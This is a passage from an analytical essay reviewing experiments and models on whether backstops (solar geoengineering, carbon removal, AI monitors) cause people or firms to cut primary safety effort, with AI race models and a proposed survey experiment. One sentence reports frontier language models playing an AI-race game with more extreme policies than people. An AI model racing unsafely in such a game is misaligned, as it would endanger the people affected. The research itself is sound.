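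People who read both texts were 0.053 standard deviations more supportive than people who read neither (p = 0.099, 95% interval from about -0.01 to 0.12). The interval is unusually narrow for groups of about 630 people because the earlier answers strongly predicted policy support, and adjusting for them reduced the uncertainty about as much as tripling the sample would have.

About 70% of people who saw the text knew afterwards that some experts consider releasing sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere promising, compared with about 20% of those who did not see it. Readers also became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts, by 0.14 standard deviations, and more worried that delay would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies, by 0.20. But their support for policy barely changed, which counts against crowding out. It also counts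 against a simple version of reverse moral hazard, because people can find a backstop alarming without wanting to do much more about the underlying problem.

### Real money and real clicks

In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk et al. (2016) gave German participants €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets. Each €1 offset paid for a 50-kilogram cut in carbon dioxide. One group read basic information about climate change, a second also read about spraying aerosols into the stratosphere, and a third read a longer text about future climate change, to test whether extra reading alone made people more generous. The groups bought an average of 4.00, 4.59 and 4.22 offsets per person, respectively.

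None of those differences is significant. As in the American carbon tax experiment, a significant rise appears only after adjustment (0.77 offsets, p = 0.011), and the adjustment includes some opinions that participants gave after reading the text. The researchers also dropped 604 of the 1,262 people who completed the experiment, 375 of them for finishing in under 12 minutes. Because the groups had different amounts to read, the 12-minute minimum could have removed different sorts of people from each group and partly undone the random assignment.

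It is also unclear why people bought more offsets after reading about spraying. Of those who read about it, 42% said they were more alarmed about climate change and 3% said they were less so, but people whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets. Merk et al. suggest that participants wanted to keep the world from needing the spraying. This fits the finding that people who opposed even laboratory research bought more offsets, though people who accepted such research did too.

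Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's 2,284 American participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about what they had read. They could donate this money to a climate charity or one of two other charities, or donate none of it. They also saw links to three real petitions, one of them on climate change, and the researchers recorded who clicked. Participants then gave their views on a carbon tax and said how likely they were to reduce their own emissions over the next year. To encourage honest answers, the researchers paid small bonuses under a scheme that rewards answers that are more common than participants predict.

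None of the five measures changed significantly compared with the group that read about racism. The table compares these results with those of the two earlier experiments. The ranges in its first two rows are calculated from the published averages and sample sizes, assuming Cherry and colleagues' two groups were the same size. The other ranges are calculated from Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's adjusted estimates.

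| Experiment and outcome | Did not read about geoengineering | Read about it | 95% range for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merk et al., offsets bought out of ten | 4.00 | 4.59 | −0.1 to +1.3 |
| Cherry and colleagues, would vote for the tax | 65.5% | 68.7% | −1.4 to +7.8 points |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 15.4% | −2.7 to +3.9 points |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, clicked the climate petition | 15.8% | 15.3% | −3.9 to +3.1 points |
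| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.71 | −0.18 to +0.01 |

At the lower ends of these ranges, purchases would fall by 0.1 offsets, or about 3%, and support for the tax would fall by 1.4 points, or about 2% of its supporters. But donations would fall by 2.7 points, or almost a fifth of the donors, and clicks would fall by 3.9 points, or a quarter of the people who clicked. Behaviour is better evidence of commitment than opinion, but when few people donate or click, an experiment of this size can miss a large proportional drop.

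Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo went further than most by running equivalence tests, which check whether the data exclude any effect larger than a chosen limit. At the strict significance level they had set, they could rule out changes of more than 5 percentage points in the chance of donating and more than 0.21 points in support for the tax. They consider effects within these limits unlikely to matter for policy. The limit for donations seems large, however, since 5 percentage points would be a third of all donors.

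They also concede that hiding the purpose so thoroughly may have made the text too subtle to affect anyone. Even so, their experiment is the most careful of those that measured behaviour, and its results make a large reaction to neutral information unlikely.

### Facebook advertisements

In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner worked with a large American environmental charity to show its Facebook advertisements to 171,607 users in June 2018. Some advertisements asked whether clean technology could help address climate change and invited users to support sensible policy. Others asked the same about solar geoengineering. Overall, 1.9% of users responded by "liking" the charity's page, and mentioning solar geoengineering instead of clean technology made no significant difference to the response.

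Only an aggressive version of the advertisement had an effect, and it did so among users interested in the environment. It called solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse" for avoiding climate action, above a picture presenting Republican climate policy as the work of madmen. Compared with an advertisement that used the same picture and attacked Big Oil without mentioning geoengineering, it raised likes by 0.61 percentage points among conservatives and lowered them by 0.74 points among liberals. Merk and Wagner's explanation is that the comparison advertisement had stirred up liberals and put off conservatives.

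In 2019 they invited about 91,000 environmentally minded users to sign up for the charity's newsletter. The results are less reassuring than the paper's title. One advertisement mentioned only cutting emissions. Another described solar geoengineering, warned readers not to be distracted by it, and ended with the same request to help the charity reduce emissions. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after the first and 0.89% after the second. Among moderates, the rate fell from 1.34% to 0.86%. It also fell among conservatives, but the difference was not significant.

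A third advertisement presented geoengineering as a way to avoid cutting emissions and also drew fewer sign-ups from liberals and moderates. But it asked people to support the charity's work on geoengineering, so their refusal is little evidence of how they felt about emission cuts. The drop after the second advertisement is stronger evidence. Merk and Wagner describe it as crowding out, but they conclude that their results overall show no consistent effect, because the same text performed differently when the charity asked for likes. In that campaign, which reached about 82,000 users, likes among moderates rose from 2.55% to 3.56%, while likes among liberals and conservatives did not change significantly.

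This may be partly because signing up is private and brings regular emails, whereas a like is public and takes a second. Facebook's software also complicates the comparison because it decides which users see an advertisement. Merk and Wagner set separate targets by political leaning to limit its influence, but this is not equivalent to random assignment.

### When crowding out appears

The newsletter result resembles one that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo report in an appendix. People who read about ordinary emission cuts rated their intention to reduce their own emissions at 3.45 out of 5, while those who read about geoengineering rated theirs at 3.25. The researchers do not count this as moral hazard because readers of the text on racism were almost as low, at 3.29. The gap arose because the text on emission cuts raised people's intentions, while the one on geoengineering did not change them.

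That is a fair reading, and the comparison was not part of the original plan. But Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo may have found a milder kind of crowding out, in which a message about a backstop replaces one that would have encouraged the primary work. For example, a legislature that holds one hearing a year on AI safety could use it to discuss kill switches instead of alignment research, and alignment might lose support even if no legislator became complacent.

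The clearest evidence of complacency comes from promotional descriptions. Cherry and colleagues cite a 2019 US experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and others, in which reading about solar geoengineering reduced support for emission cuts when the text presented it as a major solution. The most optimistic version suggested that little more would need to be done. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo note that the size and significance of the drop varied with the description. This fits the toy developer model, because a reader who believes a promotional text is working from an inflated catch rate.

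In 2017, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and three colleagues found that Americans who learned about carbon removal saw climate change as less threatening and gave less support to policies for cutting emissions, according to *Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2018). Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo report that the same four researchers tested this again in 2022, controlling for the effect of simply reading about the climate, and found no such drop. The second result considerably weakens the first.

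Before the second experiment, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz cited the first when they suggested that carbon removal may be more likely than solar geoengineering to cause moral hazard, because people see it as more benign. Spraying the stratosphere sounds dangerous, which gives people a reason to avoid needing it. If they are right, backstops for AI may differ in the same way. A monitor that checks an agent's commands sounds harmless, as planting trees does, whereas a law that lets the government shut down data centres suggests that something could go badly wrong. The monitor might then be the greater risk for complacency, even though it is also more likely to help alignment research.

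Jebari and colleagues argue that discussing geoengineering as a threat to emission cuts can itself do damage, because it implies that one could replace the other and may make policymakers more likely to treat it as a replacement. They would rather present geoengineering as a way to buy time for emission cuts. Merk and Wagner's advertisements offer only weak support for this argument. When the charity asked for likes, it did better with moderates if it said that solar geoengineering left the root cause untouched than if it presented geoengineering as an alternative to cutting emissions. But when it asked for newsletter sign-ups, presenting geoengineering as an alternative did better with liberals. The advertisements also differed in the request at the end, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the description.

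Who delivers the message could matter as much as how it is worded. In all of Merk and Wagner's experiments, the message came from an environmental charity, which has good reason to keep people interested in emission cuts. An AI company describing its own monitoring has a product to sell, and its audience may discount what it says or take it as expert reassurance. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action*, 2024) that sensible descriptions of geoengineering cause neither moral hazard nor its reverse, but that public opinion matters "a lot less than what vested interests want".

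### Experts dividing a budget

For AI, a survey of specialists would be more informative than any of these experiments on the public. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz surveyed climate researchers in April 2015, inviting 883 and getting usable answers from 253. Each respondent imagined designing a global climate strategy up to 2030 and chose what percentage of its budget to spend on cutting emissions, adapting to climate change, removing carbon and reflecting sunlight.

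Specialists in solar geoengineering and in carbon removal set aside no less for emission cuts than other climate researchers did, and the share for reflecting sunlight was low. Among the solar geoengineering specialists, 27% thought the benefits of stratospheric spraying would be very large, compared with 8% of the other respondents. Their greater optimism about the backstop was therefore not accompanied by a smaller budget for emission cuts.

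However, specialists were not randomly assigned to work on geoengineering. People who care intensely about emissions may be drawn to the subject, in which case their budgets reflect that existing concern rather than an effect of the work. About half of the respondents worked at German institutions. Merk and colleagues warn that this may over-represent critics, because a large German research programme was tasked with assessing the technology rather than developing it. Only about a quarter of the respondents, around 63 people, claimed high expertise in solar geoengineering. With a group that small, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

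Officials may also react to what they think the public will do. In a laboratory game that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe, players in the role of citizens did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, but players in the role of policymakers partly expected them to. A regulator with the same expectation might hold back a useful backstop to avoid a public reaction that would not have happened.

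### An experiment for AI backstops

Randomly assigning what each participant reads could turn the budget task into a proper experiment on AI. AI researchers, grant-makers and officials would each read one page about a powerful system that a company plans to release, then divide $10 million between alignment work and other uses, such as computer security or making the system more capable.

The three pages would be the same length and describe the same danger of misalignment, but the control page would not mention a backstop. The second page would describe a monitor that stopped 50 of 100 dangerous actions in a realistic test. The third would describe the same monitor in the style of a press release, which would give no figures and strongly suggest that the problem was now under control.

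Both descriptions should present the monitor as already paid for. Otherwise participants would have to take money from something else to fund it, and the results would reflect the monitor's cost as well as any complacency it caused. Letting participants spend on capability would also show whether they used the extra safety to justify a more dangerous system.

After dividing the money, participants would estimate what share of failures the monitor would stop. This would help separate sensible reallocation from harmful cuts. A participant who had seen the test results, estimated about 50%, and moved a little money from alignment to security might have good reasons. If participants who had read the press release estimated 95% and cut alignment much further, the additional cut would be harm caused by overselling the monitor.

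The toy model gives a rough target for the effect size the experiment should be able to detect. On the exponential curve, a backstop that catches half the failures stops reducing risk once the developer drops 0.69 of its original 4.61 units of alignment work, a 15% cut. Suppose the control group gives alignment half the budget on average, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A 15% cut would then be 7.5 percentage points, or 0.375 standard deviations, and the formula gives about 112 people per group, or 336 in total. Reaching that total would take about 1,170 invitations at the rate of usable answers that Merk and colleagues achieved.

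This is feasible for AI researchers as a whole. Getting separate answers for funders and officials would be much harder, because each would need its own sample of 336 people. Detecting a cut of 5% would take about 1,000 people per group, probably more specialists than anyone could persuade to take part. The researchers could ask participants several weeks earlier how they would divide such a budget. Adjusting for those answers would reduce the uncertainty, as it did in the American survey of 2024. They should also publish in advance the smallest cut they would consider important, so that nobody mistakes a finding of no significant effect for proof of no effect.

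A fourth group could read about a promising line of alignment research. Comparing their budgets with those of the group that read about the monitor would show whether news of a backstop displaces news that would have raised spending on alignment.

People can give away hypothetical millions without thinking hard about the choice. A foundation could make the choice more serious by promising to pick one participant at random and spend a real sum as that person chose. But participants would still be dividing someone else's money, and they would not have to worry about a competitor releasing its system first.

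## Testing what competing groups do

AI companies watch their rivals when deciding how much alignment work to do, but participants in the experiments on carbon taxes, offsets and advertisements answered alone, and nobody's payment depended on anyone else's choice. A backstop can change a group's effort even if it makes no member complacent. One company might cut back because it expects the others to rely on the backstop, while another might do more because it fears how somebody else will use it. To observe such reactions, researchers pay people to play games in which each player's earnings depend on what the whole group does.

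### A game with a shared disaster

*Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) calls the standard version the disaster game. Each player gets some money and can pay part of it into a common pot. If the pot reaches a threshold, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, everyone is likely to lose it.

Suppose four players have 100 tokens each and must together pay 160 into a pot to avoid a disaster. If each pays 40, each keeps 60. But a player who expects the other three to pay 54 each can pay nothing and keep all 100, and a player who expects the others to pay almost nothing has no reason to pay, because the pot will fall short. Each player's choice therefore depends on what they expect the others to do, which a survey of isolated people cannot capture. To study a backstop, researchers add a second way of avoiding the disaster and see whether payments into the pot change.

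Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, did this with a game in which losses shrink gradually as the pot grows, with no threshold to reach. The 120 students played online for about an hour and earned $21 on average. In each of 15 periods, the researchers put them into new groups of three and gave each student 100 units to keep or invest in mitigation, the game's equivalent of cutting emissions. A group did best if everyone invested everything, but a purely selfish player would invest nothing.

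From the sixth period on, 57 of the students also played a second stage. After seeing the group's investment, each could choose a level of solar geoengineering at no cost. The whole group got the highest level anyone chose, much as one country could spray the stratosphere for everyone. Geoengineering could not remove all the losses. The players also preferred different levels, and both too much and too little were costly.

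In the first five periods, before geoengineering was available, both groups of students invested about 48 units. After that, those without geoengineering invested 32.6 on average and those with it invested 41.0 (p = 0.029). Cherry and colleagues conclude that there was no moral hazard and that the backstop may have acted as a call to do more. Investment still fell in both groups, as cooperation usually does over the course of games like this, but it fell less among players who had the backstop.

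The researchers think the likely reason is that the players feared each other's use of geoengineering, though they did not test this separately. The chosen level of geoengineering was about 25% above the best level for the group, and the player who wanted the most set it in four out of five cases. More mitigation reduced the need for geoengineering and so limited the harm this player could do to the other two.

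If they are right, the result applies to backstops that someone else can overuse. An easily alarmed government that could shut down every large data centre would give AI companies a reason to do more alignment work, to avoid alarming it. A monitor running on one company's own servers doesn't threaten the company's rivals, so it gives them no such reason.

### Reliable and unreliable backstops

Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, tested a dangerous backstop and varied how often it worked. The 104 participants played 12 rounds in groups of four, with 200 tokens per group. Each token in the pot protected 1% of what every member had left, so 100 tokens gave full protection.

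If everyone starts with 50 tokens, selfish players would pay 10 each. When each pays c, the pot holds 4c and protects 4c% of what is left. A player who pays one more token loses the part of it that would have been protected, 4c/100, and protects another 1% of their remaining 50 − c. The loss equals the gain when 4c = 50 − c, so c = 10. The pot then holds 40 tokens, and the group loses 60% of the tokens it kept. Real players are usually more generous than this, and here they paid about twice as much.

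In half of the sessions, any single member of a group that missed the threshold could use the backstop. It either saved or destroyed everything the players had left, and they knew the odds before paying into the pot.

| Chance that the backstop works | Average pot | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Players choosing to use it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 77.9 | 7.7% | n/a |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% | 6.8% |
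| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% | 15.3% |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% | 79.5% |

An unreliable backstop made people contribute more, perhaps because one reckless member could ruin the whole group. With a reliable backstop, the average pot was 16% smaller than with none. That drop is not statistically significant, but only 48 people played with that backstop, and the estimate for individual players is consistent with anything from a fall of about 30% to a rise of about 10%. The encouraging results come from backstops that nobody would trust. The result for the reliable backstop matters most for AI, because a developer tempted to drop alignment work probably thinks its monitor works nine times in ten.

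Paying less would also have been sensible in that row. If each of the four players pays 25 of their 50 tokens, each keeps 25 for certain. If they pay nothing and rely on the 90% backstop, each keeps 45 on average. The players who kept paying were more cautious than their own earnings justified, and a company under commercial pressure may not be so cautious.

### Expecting other people to slacken

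The laboratory game in which policymakers, but not citizens, expected effort to drop was another version of the disaster game. Andrews, Delton and Kline first published it as *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). Four citizens had 100 tokens each and needed to contribute a total of 160 to prevent an otherwise certain disaster. A fifth player, the policymaker, had 60 tokens at stake and could not contribute, but could use geoengineering for free, which would either prevent the disaster or do nothing.

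The policymaker knew whether the backstop's chance of success was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The citizens knew only that these were the possible chances, and whether the policymaker had used the backstop. Since the backstop itself could do no harm, using it was the better choice unless the citizens would respond by paying too little.

The citizens paid the same whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. In a second experiment, some citizens did not know the possible odds that geoengineering would work, so they could imagine that it was almost certain to succeed. Others played a version that did not mention geoengineering. Average payments were about 50 tokens in every condition, and only slightly lower when geoengineering was mentioned.

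The policymakers behaved as though they expected geoengineering to make the citizens contribute less. When geoengineering had a 90% chance of success, 99% of them used it. At 10%, when the group most needed the citizens' money, only 39% did, and the rest gave up a free 10% chance of saving everyone, including themselves. Andrews and colleagues call this moral hazard anticipation. The same pattern could appear if some policymakers saw no point in using something that would probably fail, so the evidence for what they feared is weaker than the evidence for what the citizens did.

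The citizens' steadiness is also limited evidence, because relying on the backstop was a bad bet for them and most of them saw that. If all four paid 40 tokens, each kept 60 for certain. If they paid nothing and relied on a backstop with an average success rate of 50%, each could expect 50. The game does not test what people would do if relying on the backstop were a good bet for them but a bad one for somebody else. A developer whose failures mostly harm outsiders is in that position.

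*Climate Games* also describes an experiment without any backstop that gives some reason for concern. Groups of four faced a random penalty of 1 to 30 tokens if their contributions missed a threshold of unknown size. Although the instructions said plainly that the penalty and the threshold were unrelated, players who faced a smaller penalty guessed that the threshold was lower and contributed less. A backstop that makes an AI failure look less damaging might similarly lead people to assume that preventing the failure takes little effort.

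Wrongly expecting others to make less effort could do more damage when companies are racing, because a company that expects its rival to cut corners has a reason to do so first.

### Two companies in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online as rival technology companies. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points in that round. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for safe development, and against an unsafe rival, it earned 2, compared with 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

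Once the race ended, the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback that wiped out all its race earnings. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum risk, two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe also tie, but they keep their 68 points only one time in ten, so they average 6.8. A player who makes a single unsafe choice against a safe rival wins the whole prize at a 10% risk, for an average of about 99 points. Each player is therefore tempted to make a few unsafe choices, and if they keep responding to each other's choices, they drift towards the outcome that averages 6.8.

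From the second round on, the 338 participants in the main analysis chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted that participants would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. Participants' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task also did not predict their choices.

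The higher rate at 10% is only weak evidence of the effect that critics of backstops fear. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results and ran it months later with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The differences between treatments were not significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

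Lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 10% is like installing a backstop that stops eight setbacks in nine. If the whole difference in behaviour is real, a player with the average rate of unsafe choices would face a risk of about 6.4% on winning, down from about 51%. If behaviour had not changed, the risk would have been 5.6%, so the extra recklessness would have offset less than one percentage point of the roughly 45-point reduction.

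That is reassuring about a backstop that protects the company that owns it. It is much weaker evidence about a disaster that would harm everyone, because in the game the loser of the race was always safe and no player could endanger anyone else. The players also had no backstop to rely on and no alignment budget to cut.

The effect in the paper's title is less certain than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). Leaving out first-round choices makes the effect smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose unsafe development again. The researchers chose these analyses after their main predictions failed and describe them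 as exploratory.

The evidence that players copy their rivals is firmer. In one analysis, a rival's unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round, although the link was weaker (p = 0.057) in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless from the start. If companies behave like this, a backstop that emboldens one company could lead others to take more risks, even those without a backstop.

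*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and has frontier language models play it. The models follow more extreme policies than people do, so they would be poor substitutes for a panel of executives.

### Adding a backstop to models of a race

Most formal work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, competing firms of differing capability each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A firm that cuts safety is more likely to win, and the winner's safety level is the chance that the world avoids disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival, and at its maximum of 1, a rival's victory is as bad for the firm as a disaster.

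A simplified version with two equal firms shows what a backstop could do. Suppose enmity is 1, so each firm cares only about winning and surviving, and cutting safety by 0.1 raises a firm's chance of winning by 6 percentage points. Let S be the chance of avoiding disaster. For each small unit of safety it cuts, a firm gains 0.6 × S from better odds of winning and loses 0.5, because it wins half the time and is then less likely to survive. The firms stop cutting when 0.6 × S = 0.5, which gives S = 0.83 and a 17% risk of disaster.

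Adding a backstop that catches half of all failures halves the damage from cutting safety, so the firms would stop cutting at 0.6 × S = 0.25, or S = 0.42. But the backstop alone guarantees S = 0.5, so the firms drop their safety work completely and the residual risk rises to 50%. Only a backstop that catches more than 83% of failures leaves the world safer than having none. The single developer on the exponential curve broke even with an accurately rated backstop, but competition makes the result a net loss of safety.

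That model has one decision and no chance to respond to a rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously adjust how fast they advance their capabilities, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g below 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike only when at least one firm's capability is ahead of safety, at a rate λ that may rise with the gap. A firm's profits grow by a proportion α with each unit of its own capability and shrink by β with each unit of its rival's.

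The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means keeping level with safety. Their profits grow at a rate of α − β if both race, and at only g times that rate if both pace. Racing therefore raises growth by (1 − g)(α − β) but adds a danger of λ. If λ is smaller than the gain in growth, pacing cannot last, because either firm would do better by racing whatever the other did. If λ is above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, racing cannot last, because a leader gains from slowing down even if its rival never does. Between these two cutoffs, either pattern can last, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

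With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose λ is a constant 0.9 whenever a firm is ahead of safety. The firms can then pace each other indefinitely with no risk of disaster. A backstop that stops half of all disasters cuts λ to 0.45, below the lower cutoff, so the firms stop pacing each other and race, which creates a risk of disaster. If the firms wrongly believe the backstop works this well and it actually does nothing, they race with λ still at 0.9. If λ had been 0.4 from the start, the firms would have raced anyway, and the same backstop would have halved the danger. If λ had started at 3, the backstop would have cut it to 1.5, still above both cutoffs, and left pacing in place.

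A monitor whose records help alignment researchers would also raise g. If it raised g from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and even the reduced danger of 0.45 would rule out permanent racing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain the longer firms can hide what they have built internally, because a firm that cheats gets further ahead before its rival can respond.

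Firms may keep racing even if each knows that its rival would also like to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms whose decision to stop is permanent. If each firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster, although each would have stopped if the other had. Faster detection can even make matters worse for a while, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

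### How much speed a backstop buys

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a race between three AI labs. Each lab uses a constant share of its computing power to make its models more capable and a fixed 5% for safety research. At full speed, the labs use half of their computing power to improve capabilities and go from AI that automates coding to AI that beats the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are illustrative and come from one published scenario.

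In this model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative danger by at least 8.3%. Labs acting jointly would accept it for a 0.25% reduction, which equals the monthly discount rate. Most of the difference, 7.5 points, comes from the contest for commercial leadership. Another 0.5 points come from each lab counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

Gan tests what happens when safety research becomes more productive. If the research yields 25% more knowledge and the labs keep their old speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For larger improvements, the labs' response also cancels between about a quarter and a third of the gain.

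The paper doesn't include a backstop, but one is easy to add to Gan's equations. A backstop that prevents a share q of catastrophes multiplies both the danger and the value of each month of delay by 1 − q, so the labs speed up. The table shows approximate results calculated from Gan's published figures.

| Share of catastrophes stopped | Chance of catastrophe if labs keep their speed | Chance after labs speed up |
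|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 8% | 72% | 77% |
| 25% | 65% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 13% | 16% |

A very weak backstop does harm, and a moderate one loses much of its value. Strong backstops keep nearly all of their value, but only because the labs cannot go any faster. By the 25% row, they have already put 95% of their computing power into research, which is all they have left after safety. If they could buy more computing power in response, the results in the last two rows would be worse. Gan also holds safety work fixed, so the table leaves out any cut in alignment research, which is the response that drives the result in the simplified version of Armstrong's model.

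### Whether fear was slowing anyone down

Gan's model cannot be evidence that real companies would race despite a 75% chance of catastrophe. Its labs do, and defenders of backstops can argue from this that fear of a shared disaster never stopped the race, so a backstop has little restraint to remove. But Gan assumed that the labs would put half of their computing power into research, then calculated how strong the contest had to be to make them do so. Fear also restrains the labs somewhat, since the chance of catastrophe would be 95% without it.

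Company leaders' statements and actions support the reply better. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September Amodei publicly called for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and several rivals voiced support. Later that month six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, according to Gan, sets no limit on speed.

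Companies that race while saying they would rather slow down together fit the middle range in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where either racing or pacing can sustain itself. If they are in that range, they are already racing, so a backstop would not start a race and would make the current one less dangerous. But with the figures used above, halving the danger from 0.9 to 0.45 would also remove any later chance of the companies settling into a slower pace without outside enforcement.

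Outside enforcement would change this. The common rule that Gan considers best for the labs is drastic. It stretches the 18 months to 69, leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research, and cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. A much milder rule would be enough to protect a backstop's value. If regulators only stopped the labs from raising their capability research share above the existing 50%, a backstop that catches half of all catastrophes would lower the risk to 50% instead of 57%.

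## Comparing fallbacks that have been in use for decades

Players in laboratory games risk a few dollars, and the results of race models depend on figures that their builders chose. Drivers, bankers and governments have relied on fallbacks for decades with lives and money at stake, and researchers have records of some of the outcomes. However, governments did not adopt seat belt laws or deposit insurance at random, so it can be hard to separate the effect of a fallback from the reasons for adopting it.

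### Adaptation after the taboo

Wagner and Merk point out that adaptation has featured heavily in the Cancun Agreements of 2010 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, since environmentalists dropped their early objections to it. They mention an argument that adaptation might alert people to the need for faster emissions cuts, but they give no measurement of whether it speeds up or slows down those cuts.

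Comparing countries would not easily show whether adaptation weakens efforts to cut emissions. A bad flood can lead a government to build sea walls and tighten its climate policy in the same year, which would make adaptation look as if it encouraged emission cuts. Adaptation can also look as if it displaced cuts when it did not. Joseph Aldy, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, regards the acceptance of adaptation as evidence of three decades of insufficient emission cuts, which gave people more reason to protect themselves. If he is right, adaptation would have grown while cuts fell short even if it displaced nothing. Similarly, an AI company that monitors its models heavily and does little alignment work may have added the monitoring because its alignment work was going badly.

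There is also reason to expect sea walls to crowd out few emission cuts, because most of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to other countries. Self-interest was never a strong reason to cut emissions, so a sea wall that protects the city paying for it can't weaken that reason much.

In *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (2021), Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker describe Britain's experience with solar geoengineering. The government received a major Royal Society report on geoengineering in 2009 and funded three research projects, which ended in 2014. Britain's carbon emissions still fell by more than 30% after the report, and in 2019 the government set a legally binding target of net zero, which requires removals to balance any remaining emissions. Bodansky and Parker concede that nobody knows what the government would have done if it had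 never heard of geoengineering. The record rules out a collapse in effort but not a smaller effect, such as emissions falling by 30% when they would otherwise have fallen by 35%.

### Promised carbon removal

Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, for example by planting forests, or by burning crops for energy and burying the resulting carbon dioxide. Unlike solar geoengineering, it would address the cause of warming if it worked at the necessary scale. Most modelled pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C rely on it. In those that overshoot the limit slightly or not at all, the world removes between 71 and 281 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

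McLaren (2020), in *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques*, describes three ways in which plans to remove carbon could leave more of it in the air. In the simplest, which he calls "substitution and failure", planners drop emission cuts because they expect removal that never happens. From climate models, he estimates that planners drop about 70 tonnes of cuts for every 100 tonnes of promised removal. If 70 tonnes are then removed, the air holds as much carbon as it would have without the promise. If 50 are removed, it holds 20 tonnes more, and if none are, 70 tonnes more. McLaren assumes that none are removed, and estimates that this would add 50 to 229 gigatonnes by 2100.

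He gives an example from a model of the European Union's former target of an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. When the modellers added power plants that burn crops and store the carbon, the cut in emissions from buildings shrank from 87% to 36%, and the cut from industry from 78% to 65%. Almost 90% of the carbon removed replaced cuts elsewhere. A government that followed this plan would be left with decades' worth of badly insulated buildings if the power plants never worked.

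Carbon removal can also cause emissions, which McLaren calls rebounds. Oil companies already pump captured carbon dioxide into old fields to force out more oil. For each extra barrel, about 82 kilograms of carbon are stored underground and 117 to 155 kilograms are released. McLaren estimates that rebounds from this practice and from clearing land to grow energy crops could add 25 to 134 gigatonnes of emissions.

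The remaining effect is "mitigation foregone", where people skip emission cuts because they imagine somebody's removal will cover them. Suppose volunteers plant trees that will absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees might each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes. Each decision looks reasonable to whoever makes it, but the trees can offset at most one of the four. McLaren estimates the scale by taking all the emission cuts that would cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, then subtracting the emissions that a 1.5 °C limit still allows and the removals already planned. This leaves 182 to 297 gigatonnes.

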